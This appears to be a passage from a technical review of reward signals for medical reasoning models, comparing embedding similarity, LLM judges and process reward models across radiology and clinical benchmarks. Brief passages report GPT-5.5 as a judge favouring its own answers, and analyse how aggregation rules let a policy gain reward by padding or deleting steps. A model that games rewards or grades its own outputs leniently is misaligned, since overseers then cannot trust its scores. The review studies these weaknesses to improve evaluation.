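Radiology offers the best test of whether similarity tracks real errors, because radiologists have counted the errors in the reports of the ReXVal dataset. Six radiologists compared 200 candidate reports for 50 imaging studies with the original reports. *ReEvalMed* (2025) lists the error categories: false findings, omissions, wrong location, wrong severity, and two kinds of mistake about comparison with an earlier scan.

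BERTScore compares texts word by word, using embeddings that depend on each word's context. GREEN is an LLM judge that, as *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises it, identifies clinically significant errors and matched findings. *RadRef* (2026) took pairs of reports on the same X-ray and checked how often each metric preferred the one with fewer errors:

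| Metric | False findings | Omissions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 56.0% | 55.3% | 57.5% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |

A coin toss would score 50%. BERTScore carries some information about errors, but not much, and GREEN is far from perfect.

Other comparisons agree on the ranking but not on the size of the gap. *RadEval* (2025) found no significant relation between BERTScore and the number of significant errors when it pooled all reports, but BERTScore was among the three best metrics within single studies. GREEN did well in both settings. In *RadReason* (2025), GREEN's rank correlation with the ReXVal ratings was 0.640, and a new metric that gives reasons and sub-scores reached 0.730. *RadRef* put GREEN at only 0.399. Part of the disagreement probably comes from pooling. In the pooled data, *RadRef* found a correlation of 0.546 between the number of errors and report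 length alone, so a metric can look good by tracking length. *ReEvalMed* also warns that a high correlation with these error counts is not enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable.

Training the embedding on radiology narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In Prabhu and colleagues' own comparison within studies, their model's rank correlation was 0.336, against 0.445 for GREEN. Cosine similarity doesn't account for the number of errors or their consequences, and results from *CRIMSON* (2026), another metric based on a language model, suggest that both matter. Its error count agreed with radiologists better than its overall score did, and weighting each error by severity gave the best agreement.

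These are finished reports rather than reasoning traces, and BERTScore uses a different formula from the imaging reward's best-match score. BERTScore usually matches in both directions, so it should detect additions better than the imaging reward, which matches in only one. BERTScore's weak result on false findings therefore suggests that a one-way score may also do poorly.

### What embeddings do well

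Embedding rewards are very fast to compute. Prabhu and colleagues needed 8.8 seconds to compare 1,000 pairs of reports by cosine similarity and 2,755.1 seconds with GREEN, an LLM judge. At those speeds, scoring 15,000 outputs, roughly the number the imaging experiment would have sampled, would take just over two minutes with the embedding and more than 11 hours with the judge. A smaller judge would narrow the difference but may also miss more.

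Embedding-based rewards also give credit for different wording. A reward based on exact words would give "heart attack" no credit when the reference uses "myocardial infarction", while the medical model in Spaanderman and colleagues' comparison scored the pair at 0.88. Zhang and colleagues tested this benefit directly by training a model to write Tibetan headlines with a cosine reward. Its headlines shared fewer words with the references than those of a model trained to imitate the references, but LLM judges preferred them, with a 16.1% higher win rate. Because the embedding model was multilingual, mixed-language text could score well, so the researchers added a rule that checked the script.

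Embedding similarity is therefore more useful when an answer can be worded in many acceptable ways and a reversed fact is unlikely or easy to catch by other means. Medical reasoning meets the first condition better than the second.

### Which errors survive a correct answer

Tziakouri and Menolascina multiply the reward by correctness, so every trace that leads to the wrong decision receives zero reward, including many with a reversed fact. In the back pain example, this happens to a trace that reports warning signs and then recommends the scan.

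It does not remove errors that leave the rating unchanged. The false claim "MRI exposes the patient to a high dose of radiation" supports the right rating in the example, so a trace can include it and still reach that rating. Two mistakes can also cancel out, as they nearly did in the miscalculated sodium value. A detail that is vital to the patient may also have no bearing on the question. Whether a knee scan is appropriate rarely depends on which knee hurts, so a trace that swaps left for right can still reach the correct rating.

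The multiplication filters out more errors when the correct answer is harder to reach by accident. In the imaging data, a policy that leaned towards the most common rating, "Usually Not Appropriate", would often be right regardless of its reasoning. Questions with a numerical answer and a narrow tolerance would let fewer errors through.

The filter also has less effect as the policy improves. In a group with traces A and F and two outputs with wrong ratings, the rewards are 0.840, 0.987, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +0.83, +1.15, −0.99 and −0.99. Correctness accounts for most of the difference in advantage. Once all the sampled outputs have the right rating, similarity alone determines which reasoning the training reinforces.

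## Which clinical errors do LLM judges miss?

An LLM judge reads the text instead of comparing vectors, so it is more likely than an embedding metric to notice a missing "no" or a tenfold dose. GREEN, for example, was better than BERTScore at telling which of two radiology reports had fewer errors. What a judge misses depends largely on what its developers let it read and what they ask it to look for. In recent tests, judges with access to the patient's record caught nearly all wrong-dose and wrong-patient errors, but they did much worse on misreported values, omissions and overconfident advice.

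### What a judge can see

Suppose a patient's record shows a low potassium of 2.9 mmol/L, but a model writes that the potassium is 3.9 and needs no treatment. A judge that reads only this answer cannot detect the mistake, because 3.9 is a normal value and the conclusion follows from it. Developers can give the judge more information in three ways.

Giving the judge the patient record lets it compare the potassium value there with the one in the model's response. If the judge has a reference answer that recommends potassium, it can detect that the model's advice differs, though not necessarily why. A reference is less useful when several answers are acceptable, or when the error leaves the final answer unchanged. A third option is to replace the single overall grade, which leaves the judge to decide what matters, with a rubric. A criterion such as "reports the potassium as 2.9" directs the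 judge to the mistake, but someone has to think of that criterion in advance.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges on medical material. Of these, 132 steered the judge through its prompt, most often with a rubric. Only six had the judge retrieve outside evidence, such as guidelines or excerpts from patient records, before grading.

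### Planted errors in health-record agents

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026), Ghafouri measured how much the evidence matters. The method, borrowed from software testing, is to introduce one known error into something that works and see whether the checker detects it.

Ghafouri started with MedAgentBench, a set of 300 physician-written tasks in a simulated hospital record system. In each task, an AI agent looks up a patient's results and then answers a question, records a value or places an order. Only three tasks required a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 on replacing potassium and magnesium. Two agents produced 1,260 runs. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Scripted runs filled the gaps, bringing the total to 193 correct runs.

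Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error of a known type, and 60 copies with harmless changes such as reordered fields. Six open-weight models judged every run separately, under eight combinations of evidence and instructions.

The main measure was discrimination:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge that flags 80% of the faulty runs and 10% of the originals scores 0.70. A judge that flags everything catches every error but scores 0. The table gives averages for the six judges when they were told to examine each step.

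| What the judge reads | Discrimination, error leaves the answer unchanged | Discrimination, error changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, none could detect an error that left the answer unchanged, because the faulty run looked identical to the original. They still flagged more than half of the correct runs, so a high detection rate in that setting would have come from a tendency to flag runs whether or not they contained errors.

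The record system's responses made judges better at finding errors and much less likely to raise false alarms. They raised discrimination by 0.39 overall and by 0.64 for misreported values, which a judge can't check without the true value. Changing only the instructions never made a difference of more than 0.10.

The agent's reasoning did not improve overall discrimination, and it lowered discrimination for misreported values by 0.18. Ghafouri does not establish why. Perhaps the reasoning repeats the false value and makes it seem correct. The result suggests a risk for reasoning-based rewards, where the reasoning trace may be most of what the judge reads.

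### Which planted errors got through

The next table shows detection rates for judges that read everything, alongside the rule-based checker.

| Error | Faulty runs | Average judge | Majority of six judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
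| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |

The majority vote missed 39 of the 60 misreported values, out of about 56 errors it missed in total. Misreported values are the planted errors closest to a logical error in a reasoning trace, because the text contradicts a fact the judge has just read. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation acknowledged the contradiction. A reasoning judge can therefore identify an error and still give a passing grade, so developers need to check both the critique and the grade.

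The 95% figure for skipped lab checks overstates how well the judges recognize this error. Their discrimination for errors of this kind was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs.

Medical training did not help. MedGemma 27B, the medical version of Gemma 3 27B, had a discrimination of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the general model. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Combining the six judges raised discrimination only from 0.81 to 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped.

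Rules and judges complemented each other better, and together the checker and the majority vote caught 97% of the faults. The checker caught every fault of five types, and the majority vote caught every wrong unit and wrong code, so the remaining misses were all misreported values.

The tasks were short and used one simulated system, with one error per run. Rules, not clinicians, set the severity of each error, and only 12 errors had the highest rating. The judges were open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do better. Most of the errors were in actions, whereas the benchmark MedPRMBench has errors in the written reasoning, categorized by type.

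### Leniency towards overconfident answers

A doctor who lacks an important fact should say so or ask for it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested in July 2026 whether judges hold models to that standard. The study took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50. An answer earned credit if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and failed if it gave confident advice as though nothing were missing.

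The same four models then graded all 200 answers. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, graded a sample of 50 without knowing which model had written each answer or how the judges had graded it.

| Grader | Share of the 50 answers credited |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
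| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. In most disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the human graders. GPT-5.5 credited 16 answers that at least two of the three human graders had failed, and failed only one that at least two had credited.

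Unanimous approval from the judges was more reliable, but still not sufficient on its own. All four judges credited 31 of the 50 answers, and the stricter clinician failed about a quarter of those 31. Requiring all four to approve matched that clinician's verdicts better than using GPT-5.5 alone, though 50 answers are too few to establish the best voting rule.

Judges may also favour answers from their own developer's models. GPT-5.5 credited 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges credited 70% of them on average. Some of that gap reflects GPT-5.5's general leniency, but after adjusting for it, Afrasyab estimated a remaining advantage of about 10 percentage points. That estimate was not statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone, but the association across the four models was (p = 0.04). Excluding GPT-5.5 as a judge of its own answers raised its measured rate of overconfident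 answers from 14% to 30%.

The deletions were crude. Of the 33 shortened conversations behind the 50 graded answers, 24 broke off mid-word, 14 were still answerable, and seven were administrative or rewriting tasks rather than clinical questions. Afrasyab therefore selected the 28 answers to clinical questions that had lost important information. On those, the gap between the judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 points. The crude deletions don't seem to explain the judges' leniency, although Afrasyab made the selection alone.

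### Omissions and the reasons behind a verdict

According to Ghafouri's summary of work by Fox and colleagues, judges of AI-written clinical notes could detect added or altered content but were near chance on omissions. An omission leaves no false sentence to find, so the judge has to work out what a good answer would have contained and notice what is missing.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini judge whether answers to patients' questions left out information that the patients needed to stay safe. The models used a three-point scale, a five-point scale or a checklist for each question. The MedExpert dataset supplied 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had marked the omissions and rated their severity. Another 1,281 answers came from HealthBench.

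The main measure was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench, excluding one inflated checklist result. To find 90% of the incomplete answers using these judges, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers.

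Adding graded examples to the prompt mostly made the judges stricter. With the five-point scale on HealthBench, Llama caught 68% of incomplete answers, up from 27%. But its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64, so it was flagging more answers without getting better at telling which were incomplete.

LLM judges and clinicians often agreed that an answer was incomplete but gave different reasons. They gave the same main reason in 24.6% of these cases, partly overlapping reasons in 45.2%, and entirely different ones in 30.2%. For example, the clinician called an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy incomplete because it didn't warn about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's reason was that it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and a list of risky conditions such as pre-eclampsia. DeLucia and colleagues point out that rewriting answers to satisfy such a judge would fix the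 wrong gap.

When an LLM judge passed an answer that the clinicians had found incomplete, its explanation contained no sign of their concern in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the rubric. When a judge failed an answer that the clinicians had found complete, it had usually required details that they considered unnecessary.

The MedExpert results are stronger evidence than the HealthBench results because clinicians read and labeled the MedExpert answers themselves, whereas GPT-4.1 labeled the HealthBench answers using criteria clinicians had written. The judges did worse on MedExpert. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges under test, sorted the explanations into matching and non-matching reasons, so the percentages for reasons are less certain than the AUCs.

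### How rubrics turn nuance into criteria

A clinician who writes a rubric does the difficult thinking before any grading starts. Take the woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has a urinary infection. A made-up rubric for her case might read:

- +5 points: recommends nitrofurantoin or another antibiotic suitable at this stage of pregnancy
- +3 points: explains that the pregnancy limits the choice of antibiotic
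- −8 points: recommends ciprofloxacin or doxycycline

With the rubric, a judge mainly has to check whether certain statements are present, rather than identify the pregnancy as relevant and recall which drugs it rules out. HealthBench applies this approach to 5,000 conversations. Clinicians wrote the criteria, which include negative points for harmful content, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each one. DeLucia and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 was the best of the graders tested for HealthBench, with an F1 of 0.79 against clinicians' decisions. That is good but well short of perfect agreement, and F1 alone doesn't show whether the grader is too lenient or too strict.

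LLM judges seem to do better when clinicians write the criteria. On MedExpert, the judges wrote their own checklists, guided by examples from HealthBench, and their AUCs were 0.50 or 0.51. On HealthBench, they received the clinicians' criteria, and their AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.93. The HealthBench AUCs are inflated because GPT-4.1 had produced the labels by applying the same criteria. They still show that different models apply a given list in much the same way, but not whether the list contains everything that matters.

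An answer recommending nitrofurantoin at ten times the normal dose could earn all eight points in the example above, because no criterion mentions the dose. Ghafouri found a gap of this kind in MedAgentBench. The benchmark's grader uses rules instead of a language model, and its rules for clinical orders cover what the agent submitted but not what it looked up beforehand. Of the eight types of planted fault, the grader caught every instance of seven but missed all 38 skipped lab checks. Among 587 ordinary runs that the grader had passed, a stricter checker found nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the lab result that would justify the decision.

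Broad criteria can cover some errors that nobody predicted. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote eight criteria for second opinions on difficult cases, each worth 0 to 3 points. An opinion that includes any invented fact of clinical importance scores zero for factual accuracy. If the diagnosis or treatment plan relies on that fact, the opinion can score at most 1 on the corresponding criteria.

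But a broad criterion still leaves the difficult reasoning to the judge. Bokov and colleagues tried to improve their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, by searching for extra instructions that brought its scores closer to those of six physicians. They tuned each criterion separately on one set of cases and checked the result on another. The table shows the average distance from the physicians' scores on the second set.

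| Criterion | Best starting instructions | Best tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Management of the patient | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clinical safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

An error of 1.67 is more than half of a three-point range. Tuning considerably improved the judge's scoring of factual accuracy and management, but not of coherence of reasoning, the criterion closest to logical errors. So good agreement on one criterion is little reason to trust the same judge on another.

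### Why high agreement can hide missed errors

Many studies validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with experts. When errors are rare, agreement can be high even if the judge misses most of them.

Suppose experts find errors in 50 of 1,000 items. A lenient judge that catches 20 of the errors, missing 60%, and raises no false alarms would agree with the experts on 97% of items. A judge that approves everything would score 95%. A stricter judge that catches 45 of the errors but also flags 38 correct items would score 95.7%.

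| Judge | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Lenient | 20 | 0 | 97.0% | 0.56 |
| Strict | 45 | 38 | 95.7% | 0.66 |

The lenient judge has the highest agreement, yet it misses 30 errors while the strict one misses five. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each one flags an item:

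kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the lenient judge, which flags 2% of items when 5% have errors, chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.932. Kappa is then (0.970 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932) = 0.56. Kappa ranks the strict judge first here, but it still combines missed errors and false alarms into one number. Error recall (20 of 50 for the lenient judge, 45 of 50 for the strict one) and the false-alarm rate measure them separately.

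A judge's warnings are also less reliable when errors are rare. Only 45 of the strict judge's 83 warnings are real. Ghafouri estimated that 63% of the warnings from the best judge in the fault-injection test would be real if 5% of runs had a fault, and 25% if 1% did.

### Where judges agree well with people

The strongest result in favour of LLM judges comes from PhysAssistBench, a benchmark in which a model helps a doctor by searching records and questioning a simulated patient. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with human annotators on 3,864 rubric items. The judge and the annotators agreed on 95.37% of the items overall, and on more than 91% in every category of task and criterion.

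A low error rate can't explain the judge's high agreement with the annotators. The model under test, GLM-5, met only about 70% of the criteria across the full benchmark, so a judge that passed every item would have agreed with the annotators roughly 70% of the time. The judge and annotators disagreed on 179 items. Even if all 179 were failures that the judge passed, it would have missed only about one in seven failures, assuming the sample resembled the full benchmark.

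The conditions favoured the judge, though, because it received the correct data from the patient's record and answered a narrow yes-or-no question about each item. The annotators were researchers in AI and language processing, not clinicians, so the result shows that the judge applied written criteria much as other careful readers did. It doesn't test whether the criteria captured what a doctor would notice. The average may also hide a weakness on rare, serious errors. The category for invented facts and safety had 14 disagreements across 334 items, but Du and colleagues do not report how many of those items were real failures, so the number of disagreements could be small or large relative to the number of failures.

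LLM judges also do relatively well on clinical summaries. Li and colleagues cite Croxford and colleagues, who found strong agreement between judges and human evaluators on summaries of several documents. They also cite Chung and colleagues, whose system splits a summary of a hospital stay into single statements and checks each one against the patient's record. Its agreement with clinicians was 89% across 13,290 statements. As in PhysAssistBench, the judge had the evidence and a narrow question to answer.

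Results for summaries are mixed, however. Vasilev and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, found that LLM judges were unreliable at detecting invented facts and incoherence, and that in some cases their scores matched expert opinion less closely than BERTScore did.

Across the studies that Li and colleagues compared, agreement varied widely:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
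|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Judges tended to do best on well-defined tasks with explicit rubrics and worst on open-ended ones such as mental-health counselling. Yao and colleagues provided the comparison's one direct example of the gap between raw agreement and kappa, reporting 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

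An average can also depend on how many of the test items are free of errors. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 when it checked unaltered medical concepts, but only 0.24 when it checked deliberately altered ones. The second figure is more relevant for a reward meant to catch errors.

The review also describes errors in clinical nuance. LLM judges of diagnosis codes confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled patients' past conditions. Other judges gave credit for fluent but inaccurate text, or mistook clear organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for expertise. Judges that make such mistakes could easily score well-written reasoning traces too highly.

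### How far clinicians agree with one another

A judge's agreement with a clinician can be low partly because clinicians disagree with each other. In the missing-information test, the two independent clinicians agreed on 74% of the 50 answers. One credited 52% and the other 70%, so chance agreement was 0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.30 = 0.508, and their kappa was (0.74 − 0.508) ÷ (1 − 0.508) = 0.47. Afrasyab agreed with the stricter clinician on 94%, but that figure is less informative because Afrasyab designed the study and so was not an independent grader.

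The two clinicians disagreed on 13 answers. Judging from their totals, the more lenient one credited 11 answers that the stricter one had failed and failed two that the stricter one had credited. Grok credited nine answers that the stricter clinician had failed and failed two that the stricter clinician had credited. Its kappa with the stricter clinician was 0.55, slightly higher than the 0.47 between the two clinicians, although the uncertainty is large. On this evidence, Grok was about as lenient as the more lenient clinician. GPT-5.5's leniency is harder to defend, because it credited 17 answers that the stricter clinician had failed.

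The choice of reference can change a judge's measured agreement with experts substantially. Li and colleagues cite a summarisation study by Chen, Wen and Zulkernine in which a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first figure includes agreement with any expert on the panel, so it rises as the experts disagree more.

Planted errors avoid most of this difficulty, because whether a dose or lab value is wrong doesn't depend on a doctor's temperament. They are the better test for errors with a definite answer. Whether a reply is cautious enough, or an omission dangerous enough to matter, is still a matter of clinical opinion. A fair test of those judgements needs several clinicians and a report of how often they disagreed.

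## Do step-by-step verifiers catch more?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a reasoning trace separately, so it is less likely to overlook one false step in a trace that looks good overall. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a PRM with prompted LLM judges on thousands of medical traces containing planted errors. The PRM caught about as many wrong steps as the best judge, GPT-5.4, but wrongly flagged far fewer correct ones. The PRM still missed nearly half of the steps that skipped a necessary check.

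### Where the step labels come from

Most PRMs are language models that answer one small question at the end of each step. The model gives a raw score to a "+" token (correct) and a "−" token (wrong), and a formula turns the two scores into a probability. If they are 2.0 and 0.5, then:

P(+) = e^2.0 ÷ (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 0.82

At the usual threshold of 0.5, this step passes. In training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the step's label. If the step is labeled wrong, the penalty is −ln(0.18) = 1.7, compared with −ln(0.82) = 0.2 if it is labeled correct. The PRM therefore learns to reproduce its labels, which developers obtain in very different ways.

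One option is to pay people to label the steps. According to Zheng and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues were the first to show, using human labels on mathematics solutions, that PRMs clearly outperform models that score only the whole solution. Human labels are expensive, and in medicine the annotators have to be clinicians.

Math-Shepherd, another mathematics project, replaced the annotators with sampling. A language model continues from a step several times, and the step's label depends on how often those continuations reach the right answer, so no one has to judge whether the step is true. MedS³, a system that trains small medical models partly on their own output, uses a similar tree search on medical questions.

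This works best when the right answer is hard to guess, such as a long number. Many medical datasets use multiple-choice questions instead. Suppose that after a false step, each continuation guesses at random among four options. The chance that at least one of eight continuations picks the right option is 1 − 0.75^8 = 0.90, so a rule that calls a step good if any continuation succeeds would approve 90% of such false steps.

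Using the share of successful continuations is better, but it can still rank steps in the wrong order. The counts below are illustrative.

| Step | True? | Correct continuations (of 8) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound first step in a very hard case | Yes | 1 | 0.125 |
| False step followed by guessing | No | 2 | 0.25 |
| Invented test result that supports the right diagnosis | No | 7 | 0.875 |

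Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) pointed out the problem in the first row in *Med-PRM*. Sampling undervalues sound early steps when the model then fails to reach the correct answer. The last row resembles a real trace in MedPRMBench that includes an invented result for AFP, a blood marker of some tumours, relies on it in later steps, and still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma. Continuation labels measure how useful a step is for reaching the answer, not whether the step is true.

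Yun and colleagues label steps by their content instead. Their system retrieves medical documents, including clinical guidelines, and a language model checks each step against them, so a lucky guess later in the trace no longer affects the label. The labels can still be wrong when the documents don't cover the point or the labelling model misreads them.

### MedPRMBench and its planted errors

Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba released MedPRMBench in April 2026 and later revised it. The revised test set has 6,500 questions and 113,910 labelled steps. Each question has one correct and one faulty trace. Another 6,870 questions are for training.

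The questions come from seven existing medical datasets. The team kept only those that GPT-4o-mini got wrong in at least four of eight attempts. For 57% of the test questions, the correct trace is based on experts' written reasoning about a case. Language models wrote the other traces, and the team kept only those that reached the right answer.

Language models then rewrote each correct trace to include errors from a list of 14 types, and a program compared the two versions to find which steps had changed. Finally, 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the traces and labels, and in nearly every case a second physician checked the first one's work.

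In their review, physicians found mistakes in 12.2% of the supposedly correct traces, including 17.7% of the expert-written ones. Averaged over three training runs, a PRM trained on the reviewed data caught 76.7% of wrong steps, compared with 70.1% without the review. The share of fully correct traces in which the PRM flagged something fell from 5.6% to 2.1%.

The main measure is the PRMScore, which averages two F1 scores:

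PRMScore = ½ × F1 for wrong steps + ½ × F1 for correct steps

A program that approved every step would score 38.5. The next table shows some of the 20 prompted judges, the released version of Med-PRM, and the PRM the team trained from Qwen3-8B. The two right-hand columns cover the faulty traces, which contain both wrong and correct steps.

| Verifier | PRMScore | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
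|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5% | 30.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 39.0 | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 46.8 | 9.7% | 3.6% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1 | 83.8% | 60.1% |
| PRM trained on MedPRMBench | 86.6 | 75.7% | 4.8% |

The average faulty trace in the benchmark has about three wrong steps and seven correct ones. At these rates, GPT-5.4 would flag 2.4 of the wrong steps and 1.8 of the correct ones in such a trace. The trained PRM would flag 2.3 wrong steps and 0.3 correct ones. Med-PRM would flag 2.5 wrong steps and 4.2 correct ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms. In reinforcement learning, each false alarm would penalize the policy for a correct step.

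Med-PRM may do better when given retrieved documents, since it was built to check steps against them. Zheng and colleagues converted the traces to the input format of their own PRM, which contains the question and the reasoning but no retrieved documents.

The trained PRM flagged a step in only 2.0% of the fully correct traces. If its 4.8% false-alarm rate applied equally to every step of every trace, it would have flagged about one in three. Most of its false alarms must therefore fall in traces that do contain an error, perhaps because an incorrect step makes the correct steps after it look doubtful.

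### PRMs trained on mathematics

Many more PRMs exist for mathematics than for medicine, but the mathematics PRMs mostly don't transfer to medicine. Zheng and colleagues tested six, first checking whether each could reproduce its published results on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark. Only three could. The best of those three, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, flagged 31.7% of wrong medical steps. Another, trained on human labels for mathematics, flagged 4.7% and approved almost everything.

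Transfer worked better from medicine to mathematics than the reverse. The medical PRM scored 55.3 on ProcessBench with no mathematical step labels, fourth among ten PRMs, although the leader scored 73.1. The base model seems to matter a great deal for this transfer. A PRM built from Llama 3.1 8B with the same medical data did slightly better than the Qwen version on MedPRMBench but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench.

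A verifier that follows arguments well but lacks medical knowledge can pass a false claim about a drug, because the claim may not contradict anything else in the text the way a mathematical error often does.

### Recall for each type of error

The PRMScore doesn't show the large differences between types of error. This table gives the trained PRM's recall for all 14 types, based on the physicians' final labels. A step can have more than one type of error.

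| Planted error | Labelled steps | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, unit or calculation | 904 | 97.5% |
| Reasonable alternatives dismissed | 691 | 96.8% |
| Misleading distractor accepted | 1,034 | 95.5% |
| Redundant step | 2,880 | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | 1,044 | 91.5% |
| Invented finding or source | 3,888 | 86.4% |
| Confident claim that contradicts the case | 1,411 | 86.3% |
| Too few possible diagnoses considered | 2,135 | 84.9% |
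| Advice unsuited to this patient | 1,264 | 81.0% |
| Wrong time or causal order | 1,882 | 73.6% |
| Contradiction between steps | 1,764 | 71.3% |
| Missed safety check | 1,900 | 68.8% |
| False medical fact | 7,248 | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 1,124 | 53.4% |

The PRM missed more than a quarter of the contradictions between steps, the planted errors closest to what people usually mean by a logical error. It did better on advice that ignored the patient's circumstances, such as an adult dose for a child. It missed about a third of the false medical facts, which were by far the most common error. A sentence with a false fact can be fluent and consistent with the surrounding text, so an 8-billion-parameter model can't detect the mistake unless it has learned the fact.

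The near-perfect result for numbers calls for some caution because one planted error is easy to spot. The solution converts 3.5 mm to 3.5 cm immediately after stating that 10 mm make 1 cm. The wrong coefficient in the corrected-sodium calculation is subtler because nothing else in that solution contradicts it.

It isn't clear whether GPT-5.4 has the same weak spots. For each error type, Zheng and colleagues report prompted judges' scores on all steps of the traces that contain it, and most of those steps have some other label. GPT-5.4 scored 78.0 on traces with a missed safety check, for example, but it could have done so while missing many of the safety errors.

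### Why omissions are hard to score

A PRM scores each step the policy writes, so a step the policy leaves out can't receive a low score.

In one example that Zheng and colleagues used to guide the planting of errors, a woman may have a blood clot in her lung. She needs a CT scan with contrast dye, which can harm the kidneys, and her last kidney test was three months ago. The correct trace includes requests for a new kidney test and any history of reactions to contrast. The faulty trace goes straight to the scan, based on the conclusion that contrast is safe because she has no known allergies.

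The label "wrong" applies to the step that proceeds to the scan. To agree with that label, a verifier must detect what is missing, as the LLM judges that looked for omissions had to. To catch a tenfold overdose, it only has to assess the sentence containing the dose. This may explain why recall is so much lower for missing prerequisites than for wrong numbers. Narrowed diagnoses are omissions too, but the faulty traces often contain explicit signs of them, such as a statement that other diagnoses can be set aside, and recall there is 84.9%.

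The program that compares the two versions of a trace discards any faulty version that has no steps with new or altered text. If a model deleted the kidney test and left every other sentence unchanged, the program would discard the example. The 53.4% recall for missing prerequisites therefore comes from omissions that also changed the wording of a visible step. Recall is probably lower for omissions that leave the remaining text unchanged, but the benchmark is not designed to measure it.

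Training could make this worse, depending on how developers combine the step scores. A common choice is to score the whole trace by its lowest step, as Zheng and colleagues do when they rank traces. Suppose four steps score 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.92, and the 0.60 belongs to a necessary kidney test that the PRM is unsure about:

| How the scores combine | With the kidney test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
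| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sum | 3.37 | 2.77 |

Deleting a step can never reduce the lowest score if the other scores stay the same. The best-match similarity reward has the opposite flaw, since adding a false sentence can never reduce it. Summing the step scores would penalise the deletion but also reward padding. With the lowest score or the average, the only protection against a missing step is for the PRM to mark down the later step that depended on it. The trained PRM did that for about half of the missing prerequisites.

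It is also unclear how much a trace should contain. Doctors don't write down routine checks, so a verifier that required them all would flag many sound, concise traces. MedPRMBench treats unnecessary tests as errors. Deciding whether a missing check is a dangerous omission or just wasn't written down often takes clinical judgement.

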